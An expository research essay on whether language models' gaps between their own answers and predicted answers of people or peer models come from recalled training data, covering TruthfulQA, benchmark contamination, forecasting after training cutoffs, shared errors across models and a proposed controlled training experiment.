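A model can learn a false belief from its training data, and models trained on much the same text can learn the same one. The data may also describe what people believe, so both a model's own answer and its predicted peer answer can come from memory. An absorbed claim is one whose answer, true or false, may have appeared in the model's training data. The meaning of a belief gap on such a claim depends on what that data contained.

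### Four kinds of training data

The table uses the left-brain myth as an example, with people as the peer group. The example is inferred from how models learn, and its percentages are invented.

| What the training data contained | Own answer | Predicted share of people who say "true" | Belief gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth only, such as a textbook on how the brain works | "False" (right) | About 10% | 10 points |
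| The misconception only, such as tips for teaching left-brained pupils | "True" (wrong) | About 90% | 10 points |
| The misconception and its debunking, such as an article on popular myths | "False" (right) | About 65% | 65 points |
| Neither | A guess | Close to its own answer, or about 50% | 0 to 50 points |

A model trained only on the truth and a model trained only on the misconception have the same small gap between their own answer and their prediction of others' answers, so a small gap doesn't show whether the answer is right. The gap is large when a model's training data includes both the misconception and its debunking, but the model's own answer is then already right and the gap adds nothing to it. The gap can be misleading when the claim is absent from the training data. If the model guesses "false" and predicts 50% because it has no information about what people think, the gap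 is 50 points.

A model trained on a sentence saying that "many people wrongly believe" the claim can produce both its answers from that sentence alone, without using any evidence about brains or reasoning about people. The gap between the two answers still carries some information, because whoever wrote the debunking knew the truth and knew that others didn't, like the voters who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. But if 25 models were trained on the same article, their gaps come from one source, which violates the theory's independence condition. A mistaken debunking would also produce a large gap, in favor of a falsehood.

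The surprisingly popular rule needs a panel of models trained on different texts. Suppose each of 25 models was trained on either the misconception alone or the misconception and its debunking, and all of them predict that the panel will answer as people do. If five were trained on the debunking, 80% of the panel answers "true", which is below the average prediction of 85%, so the rule correctly picks "false". If only three were, 88% answer "true", which is above the average prediction of 87%, so the rule picks the misconception.

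The evidence that models recall the gaps between their own answers and the answers they predict from people is indirect. Models did comparatively well on the widely debunked autism myths in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, and they rejected most of the psychological myths that Koopman and Zuccon gave them. Both results would be expected if the models had been trained on debunkings of the myths, but also if they had been trained only on correct statements of the facts. Neither study asked models to predict what people would answer.

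The survey by Nguyen and colleagues did ask for them, and its results suggest that recalled debunkings do not usually cause the gaps. Most of the gaps it found were on aphorisms and political opinions, which are rarely debunked.

### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguished two reasons why a language model might give a false answer. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that 1,241 × 123 is 14,812 (it is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough. It also gave the false answer that coughing can help stop a heart attack. GPT-3 was trained to imitate text from the web, so if people often write this there, the model is likely to repeat it. The paper called such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely under the distribution of the training text.

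TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. For 437 of them, candidates were tested on the largest GPT-3, and those it consistently got right were dropped. The other 380 were written without this test. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of 250. "No comment" counted as true, so the share of answers that were both true and informative is more revealing. It was 21% for the model and 87% for the person.

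If imitation causes the errors, models that imitate their training data more closely should make more of them. Larger models did tend to be less truthful, including in model families that Lin and colleagues had not used to filter the questions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better than smaller ones on control questions that had the same form but involved no misconception, which suggests that the phrasing of the questions did not cause the drop in truthfulness.

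Those models mostly fit the misconception-only row of the table. Many current models probably belong in the row below, partly because of TruthfulQA. The benchmark supplies true answers, false answers and a supporting source for each question, so training on it exposes a model to each misconception together with its correction. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites earlier work as evidence of such contamination. A large belief gap on a TruthfulQA question could therefore result from memorizing the benchmark.

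A model can also score well on TruthfulQA without knowing anything about the claims. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that can partly separate the benchmark's correct answers from its incorrect ones using six surface features of an answer's text. The cleaned version of the benchmark keeps 476 of 790 question pairs. In the same audit, the classifier ranked a correct item above an incorrect one 52.5% of the time on BoolQ, compared with 50% by chance. Surface cues should therefore matter little for the panel experiment by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, which used BoolQ.

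### Finding out what a model has read

Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to infer what a model was trained on, sometimes from its output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving the leaked items zero credit lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. However, a model that fails to reproduce an item may still have been trained on it.

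Another approach is to reword the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on 100 MMLU questions in the original wording and in two altered forms. If accuracy falls when only the wording changes, the model was relying on familiar wording. This method works for memorised questions but not for absorbed claims, because a model trained on dozens of articles about the left-brain myth will recognise it in any wording.

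Developers can delete copies of a benchmark before training, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions can remain. The discussions matter most for belief gaps because they would expose a model to what other people think.

Researchers have more control if they leak the items themselves. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) gave models extra training in which selected MMLU or TruthfulQA items appeared one, three or five times. It also trained a clean copy of each model on the same number of examples without those items, so any difference between the two copies should come from the leak. The study tested a way of correcting contaminated scores, but the same design would suit research on belief gaps.

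### Questions about events after training

Absorbed claims are easier to separate from shared errors when the questions are about future events, because no model can have read about the outcomes. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) took 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. He reworded them as statements and asked 15 models how likely each was to be true. One statement was that the Doomsday Clock would stand at 60 seconds or less to midnight by the end of January 2026.

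Douven scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). A model that gives 73% to a true statement scores (1 − 0.73)² = 0.073. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The table gives the scores for the average estimate of ten large commercial models and of five small models run on local hardware.

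| Questions | Large models | Small models | Extra error of small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set of 208 | 0.254 | 0.345 | 35.8% |
| 94 resolved after every model's training cutoff | 0.312 | 0.340 | 8.9% |

Of the 94 clean questions, 48 come from the original set and Douven added the other 46. On the original 48 alone, the small models' extra error was 13.4%, so the added questions don't explain the drop.

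The lead shrank because the large models did worse on the clean questions, while the small ones scored about the same. One would expect this if the large models had been recalling outcomes. Four of the five small models had training cutoffs before any of the questions were resolved, so those four had no outcomes to recall.

A lack of recent background could also explain part of the drop. GPT-5.4's training data ended in September 2024, at least a year before the clean questions were resolved, and a model that is a year out of date will forecast badly even if it never knew any of the outcomes. The small models' steady scores suggest that the clean questions were not harder, but those models had shown no forecasting skill, so harder questions might not have lowered their scores.

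Both groups would also have scored better on the clean questions by answering 50% every time, so the 8.9% doesn't show that small models forecast nearly as well as large ones.

All 11 models with questions resolved both before and after their cutoff were more accurate on the earlier ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 69.9% of 156 questions resolved before its cutoff and on 44.2% of 52 resolved later. Only two models, both from Google's Gemini family, gave significantly more extreme probabilities on the earlier questions, so high stated confidence is not a reliable sign that a model has absorbed the answer.

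Douven also trained two programs on the older questions to combine the 15 estimates. They scored 0.241 and 0.264 on the clean questions, an improvement on 0.313 for a simple average. He attributes the improvement to differences between the models' errors, but much of it may come from avoiding extreme estimates. One formula he found uses only Gemini Pro's estimate minus Claude Haiku's, and it scores 0.243 with output that always stays between 27% and 73%. The programs were still better at telling true statements from false ones, ranking a true statement above a false one 63% to 66% of the time, while the simple average did no better than chance.

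Douven asked models only for their own answers, so his data contain no belief gaps. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also asked for predictions about other models on their forecasting set, Predict-the-Future. Its 100 yes-or-no questions cover events that took place after the models' training cutoffs but whose outcomes were already known when the researchers wrote the questions. On average over the five models, a single answer was right 50.7% of the time. The averages for the five ways of combining answers ranged from 49.1% to 52.5%, with the surprisingly popular rule at 50.5%.

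Peer predictions may still be useful despite these results. In theory, they can help find information in a panel only if some members have evidence that bears on the truth. Single answers here were no more accurate than chance, so there is no sign that any model had such evidence.

The models nevertheless answered consistently. Adjusting the temperature changed a model's most common forecast in only 3.8% of cases, whereas coin tosses would have changed it about half the time. A model that lacks information about an outcome therefore tends to repeat a default answer. Someone who measures a model's own answer by counting repeated replies could easily mistake this consistency for knowledge.

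Comparing BoolQ with Predict-the-Future comes closest to comparing claims inside and outside the training data. The surprisingly popular rule beat a majority vote by less than half a point on each, a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions. The two sets also differ in much more than whether the models could have read the answers.

### Agreement without knowledge

Models can agree even when there is nothing to know. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 prompts, each with 32 random characters followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. They measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa:

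κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The highest value was 0.35. If two models chose each letter equally often, chance agreement would be 25%, and a κ of 0.35 would mean they agreed on 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.75 = 51% of the prompts.

A shared bias towards one letter can't explain this. If two models each chose A 70% of the time and the other letters 10% of the time each, they would agree on 52% of prompts by chance, and κ would be 0. The strings must push both models towards the same letter. A string containing a "B", for example, may make both more likely to choose B.

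Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the agreement comes from shared inductive biases, meaning tendencies in how the models generalise, and not from shared knowledge. The test does show that models can agree without shared knowledge. But the models have both training text and similar designs in common, and the test can't show which one causes the agreement. It also doesn't show that the same tendencies cause models to make the same factual mistakes.

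In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used questions that look factual but have no answer. They had 13 models from four families write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts in 17 subjects and mark one option as correct. One question was about which two particles take part in the fictional "Peterson interaction". Other models then answered the questions without seeing which option the writer had marked.

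| How the model wrote the question | Models chose the marked answer | Researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 54% | 35% |
| After writing a paragraph about the invented concept | 86% | 55% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The models answering the second kind of question never saw the paragraph. The researchers guessed the answers to 340 of the questions themselves, and their success shows that the wording contained clues. For example, most of the question writers made the marked answer the longest option in over half of their questions that followed a paragraph. But the models did much better than the researchers, so they must have picked up something else too. Some models also declined to answer some questions, and the percentages exclude those cases. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of the direct questions.

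The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and Zhou and colleagues measured agreement between the model that wrote a question and the models that answered it, rather than between two models answering independently. The result still matters for peer predictions, because a model that projects its own answer onto others could predict their answers accurately even when a claim has no true answer. Such accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model knows anything about the claim.

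Models differ in how much they conform. In *The One-Word Census*, Phi-4 gave something other than the most common answer 73% of the time, and 32% of its answers were ones no other model gave. But a model that gives an unusual answer when asked to name a tree, for example, may still make the same factual errors as other models.

### Shared mistakes in mathematics and science

A mathematics problem has a definite answer and many possible wrong answers, so two models that give the same wrong answer probably didn't do so by chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took 128 problems each from the benchmark MATH and the American competition AIME, and collected 200 answers to each problem. They then looked at the problems on which a model's most common answer was wrong.

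| | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the most common answer was wrong, by model | 3.9% to 25.8% | 3.9% to 75.8% |
| Share of wrong answers that were the same wrong answer | 65% to 87% | 20% to 63% |

The selection of problems inflates the second row. It tends to exclude problems with scattered errors, because a wrong answer can be the most common one only if many replies share it. The lowest error rate, 3.9%, amounts to only five problems. Comparing models is more informative. When several models erred on the same MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

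*LLMs as a Jury* reports more favorable results. Its panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, and each model solved every problem once. The table shows how often all four gave the same wrong answer, an error that no method based on agreement could detect.

| Test | Subject | Same wrong answer from all four |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0% |
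| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 1.4% |
| GPQA | Graduate science, four options | 3.0% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 4.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge, ten options | 14.3% |

*LLMs as a Jury* interprets this to mean that errors are largely specific to each model in mathematics and partly shared in science. In the shared errors on GPQA, all four models applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a quantity in the textbook's usual unit. But the division between subjects is less clear than this interpretation suggests, because the panel shared more errors on OlympiadBench than on GPQA.

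The figure for MMLU-Pro is the most relevant to factual claims and by far the highest. Shared beliefs, misleading options or mistakes in the answer key are more likely explanations than the ten-option format, which *LLMs as a Jury* says forces wrong answers to coincide. With ten options, wrong answers should coincide less often than on GPQA, which has four. If four models all erred and picked wrong options at random, they would all choose the same one 3.7% of the time with four options and 0.1% of the time with ten.

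The problem is worse for true-or-false claims. Errors had a correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 between models in the same family, and 0.68 between repeated answers from one model. This correlation measures whether models fail on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer. But a true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer, so models that fail on it always agree, and the reassuring results from mathematics don't carry over to claims such as the left-brain myth.

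### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Agreement can still be evidence, though not proof, that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 replies that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA and AIME, and each participant asked each assigned question 50 times. Ding examined how the share of replies giving the most common answer related to whether that answer was right.

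The rank correlation between how much a model's replies agreed with each other and whether its answer was right was positive in all 12 comparisons but never strong. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and it would be 1, or as close to 1 as ties allow, if every right answer had more agreement than every wrong one. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, and the largest model had the lowest on both tests. That model's replies also agreed with each other the most on GPQA. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its replies gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

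Part of the agreement came from the letters labeling the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across orders on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models tended to avoid option D, whatever answer it contained.

These correlations measure how well a model's agreement with itself predicts whether it is right. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same data to estimate how much agreement on wrong answers would remain if each reply were drawn independently from the model's usual preferences on that question. They found that 81% to 93% would remain on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open models that they tested under a different procedure, practically all of it would remain. Asking a model 50 times therefore mostly measures how strongly it prefers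 an answer, and doesn't provide 50 separate pieces of evidence.

Agreement between different models is a better sign that an answer is right, but how much better depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury*, unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA percentages imply that the panel was unanimous on only 26 of 198 questions and wrong on six of those.

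The GPQA results may also understate how often models share errors. The panel's most common answer was right on 36.9% of the questions, whereas Ding measured 63% accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the panel's members, on 48 GPQA questions. Weaker members could account for some of the difference. But the grading program may also have misread some replies, or some may have been cut short, which would have made the panel appear unanimous less often than it was.

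Ding also compared GPT-4.1's errors with those of three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures account for which wrong letters each model tends to choose. The excess over chance is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. An earlier study of more than 350 models, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that two models agreed at a similar rate, 60%, when both were wrong.

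All four models in Ding's comparison were marked wrong on six of the 46 questions, but the answer key may be wrong on some of them. On one, the key gives B and every model answered D. If D is correct, shared knowledge has been counted as a shared error. Researchers studying shared misconceptions therefore need to check the key most carefully on questions where every model's answer differs from it.

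### How to test whether belief gaps are recalled

No published study appears to compare belief gaps on claims known to be in a model's training data with gaps on claims known to be outside it, though researchers could do so.

The easier way is to add predictions to Douven's experiment. GPT-5.4's cutoff is September 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's is August 2025. In the original set, 129 questions were resolved between those dates, so Claude could have read the outcomes and GPT-5.4 could not. Researchers could ask both models for their own probability and, in a separate chat, for the average probability that the other 14 models would give. They could then check these predictions against those models' actual answers, which are already in Douven's data. The 52 questions resolved after both cutoffs would show how the two models differ when neither could have read the outcome.

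This would distinguish claims whose answers a model learned in training from claims that were absent from its training data. It would provide little evidence about misconceptions, because few people write debunkings of market questions. Testing misconceptions requires control over the model's training data.

Researchers could start with obscure but checkable claims, half of them true, that a model gets right about half the time. They would divide the claims at random into five groups and train the model further on a different kind of text for each group.

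| Text about the claim | Expected gap if the model recalls it | Own answer |
|---|---|---|
| States the truth | Small | Right |
| States the falsehood | Small | Wrong |
| States the truth and says that most people get it wrong | Large | Right |
| States the falsehood and says that most people wrongly believe the truth | Large | Wrong |
| None | No consistent pattern | Right about half the time |

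The false debunkings in the fourth row are the most important part of the test. If they produce gaps as large as the genuine debunkings do, a gap reflects what the model has read about people's beliefs, not which answer is correct. The gap would be a sign of truth in its own right only if it differed between right and wrong answers even where the text didn't mention what anyone believes.

Researchers could train several copies of the model and rotate the claims through the groups, so that each claim appears with every kind of text. A clean twin, as in *When Benchmarks Leak*, would show what the extra training changes in general. Researchers would also need to survey people about the same claims, because without a survey they could measure the gaps but not how accurate the predictions are.

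A study would need about 290 claims per group to detect a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 1,250 per group to detect a difference between 70% and 75%. Douven's 94 clean questions and the 100 in Predict-the-Future are far too few for either comparison.

One remaining weakness would be that a claim repeated five times in extra training may not affect a model in the same way as a myth that appeared thousands of times in ordinary text. Training a small model from scratch on controlled text would avoid this problem, but a small model may learn too little about people to predict what they believe.
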